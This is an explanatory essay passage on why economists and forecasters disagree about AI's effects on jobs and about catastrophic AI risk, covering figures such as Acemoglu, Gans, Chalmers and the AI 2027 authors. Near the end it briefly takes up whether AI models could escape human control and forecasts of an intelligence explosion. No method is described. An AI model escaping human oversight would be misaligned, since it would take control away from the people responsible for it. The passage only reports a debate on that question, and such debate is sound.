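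How much weight people give to past technologies probably explains more. In Slow Boring's *Will A.I. take your job?*, Matthew Yglesias complains that economists rely too heavily on 250 years of industrial history and too little on the rest of the human past. His co-host Jerusalem Demsas and the journalist Timothy Lee expect AI to displace jobs gradually, as earlier technologies did. Another year of employment figures can't show which period is the better guide. Luis Garicano takes something from both sides, saying in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one, but that clinical trials and regulators will limit how fast new drugs reach patients.

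The concerned side also has more to prove. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that people who predict something unprecedented have to give a theory, whereas sceptics can say that it has never happened. Another commenter agreed that this probably explains why the concerned group's arguments are longer, but said that long, complex arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

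Commercial and professional interests also matter, and each side suspects the other of being swayed by them. In August 2026 *The Economist* called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing" in an article about his career, which he called a hit piece. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* reports that many economists suspect his views on AI prompted the article. The Mint column *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's views on AI need to be debated* argues that the magazine's position on AI policy suits the big AI companies. Neither claim shows who is right about jobs. The research supports a wide range of views. Watson cites a review of 74 studies whose estimates of AI's effect on employment range from a 20% loss to a 25% gain.

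People who warn about AI may also have personal reasons for doing so. The commenter who distrusts long arguments pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair reason to check the researchers' arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them without checking.

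Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute thinks the deeper cause is philosophical. In extracts printed in New Savanna's *Five core issues underlying AI debates, a useful classification* (2026), he writes that nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy, so people fill the gaps in the evidence with philosophy, politics and sometimes loyalty to a group. He lists five disagreements:

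- whether language models can be conscious
- whether governments should act before harm occurs or learn from experiments
- whether more capable AI tends to have better values
- whether language models can produce new explanations
- whether AI will replace workers or help them

The second and third fit Acemoglu and Gans well. Gans wants experiments, while Acemoglu wants limits, and only Gans clearly separates how intelligent a system is from how good its goals are. The last two are less philosophical than Chalmers suggests, because new evidence about them keeps arriving. Mathematicians can check whether an AI's proof is new, and economists can count how many people a firm employs.

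Forecasters may also disagree because a single percentage hides how much they don't know. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Suppose the evidence gives 5% support to a catastrophe and 60% to no catastrophe, leaving 35% unknown. One person could then report a risk of 8% and another a risk of 35% without disagreeing about the evidence.

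### People who changed their view

Six of the 11 concerned participants in the 2023 study lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one mentioned a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Most of the reasons therefore concerned events outside the study, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by debate.

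Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have revised their forecasts in both directions. By the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, because of events since publication and improvements to their model. A year later, METR's report on Anthropic helped bring their forecasts forward again. Through these revisions, they kept the idea that automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

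Acemoglu has changed his description of AI more than his conclusion. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* quotes an earlier article in which Acemoglu wrote that AI's abilities involved nothing close to true reasoning, and urged people to stop worrying about evil superintelligence. Alexander objected that the harm AI does now is no evidence about what it will do later. By autumn 2026 Acemoglu accepted that the models' abilities were real and developing fast, and called the models increasingly dangerous. He still saw no compelling evidence that they would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better.
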